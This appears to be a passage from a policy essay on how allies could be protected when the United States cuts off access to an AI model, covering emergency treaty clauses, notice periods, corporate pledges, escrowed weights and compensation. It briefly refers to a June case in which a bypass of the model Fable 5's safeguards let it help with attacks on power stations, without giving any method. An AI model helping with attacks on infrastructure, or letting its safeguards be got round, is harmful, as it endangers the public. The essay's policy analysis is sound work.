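The United States, like any government, is unlikely to sign a treaty promising never to cut off an ally. If officials learned that a model was helping someone attack power stations, they would restrict it whatever they had signed, and their voters would probably approve. Trade treaties usually allow for such emergencies. The main agreement on trade in goods lets members restrict trade when they consider it necessary for their essential security in wartime or another international emergency. Foreign customers know that a government would restrict access in an emergency, so an absolute promise would reassure them very little.

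A government could more easily keep a promise about how it will act in an emergency. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent countries ask for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails. Countries already negotiate similar terms for energy and weapons supplies. The German Marshall Fund also proposes a transatlantic working group where governments could settle disputes over access before they became public. Such a group might have helped in June if the Commerce Department had been willing to wait for it to meet.

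Notice periods involve a harder trade-off. With 30 days' notice in June, Anthropic might have fixed Fable 5's safeguards before any customer lost access, but anyone who knew the bypass could have kept using it in the meantime. A better rule would let officials block the dangerous ability immediately and require notice before they withdrew access to the rest of the model. A hosted model's provider can often block a single ability, for example by refusing all requests that look like hacking while still answering questions about tax law. The rule would work less well if nobody yet knew which requests were dangerous.

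Companies can also make promises about access. After President Trump's tariffs of April 2025 unsettled European customers, Microsoft published its European Digital Commitments. RUSI reports that Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. The pledge gives customers a well-funded legal ally, and officials might hesitate to issue an order they would have to defend before a judge. But a company must normally obey an order until a court suspends it, and Legion's lawsuit over the June order had produced no reported ruling after more than five months.

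A stronger pledge would place a copy of the model in Europe with a trustee, who could release it to customers if the hosted version disappeared. But sending the weights to the trustee would be an export, so the American government could forbid the arrangement or attach conditions that defeated its purpose. The government would probably be more willing to allow this for an older model, if foreign customers could already get similar abilities elsewhere. A hospital that lost access to the newest model could then at least run an older one it knew.

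The United States and the EU have committed to pursuing a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. A similar agreement for AI tests would spare developers from taking every test twice, but it wouldn't stop Washington from withdrawing a model that had passed. If European testers had examined the same model, though, their governments could challenge a weak American claim about its dangers, as European aviation regulators could when they reviewed the 737 MAX themselves.

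Allies also have leverage against a cut-off. Making advanced chips depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on factories in Taiwan, so the United States needs its partners' cooperation too. Threatening to withhold it would be risky, since a chip shortage would also hurt the allies. Lost sales are a milder deterrent, and the losses fall mainly on companies like Anthropic, not on the officials who order the cut-off.

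Compensation would put some of the cost on the government that made the decision. Under an agreement with its allies, the United States could keep the right to cut off a model without warning, but would have to compensate customers in those countries for their losses unless it showed their governments evidence of the danger within, say, 30 days. Officials could still act as soon as they learned of a threat, but they would have a reason to restore access once it had passed, or to explain to allied governments why they couldn't.
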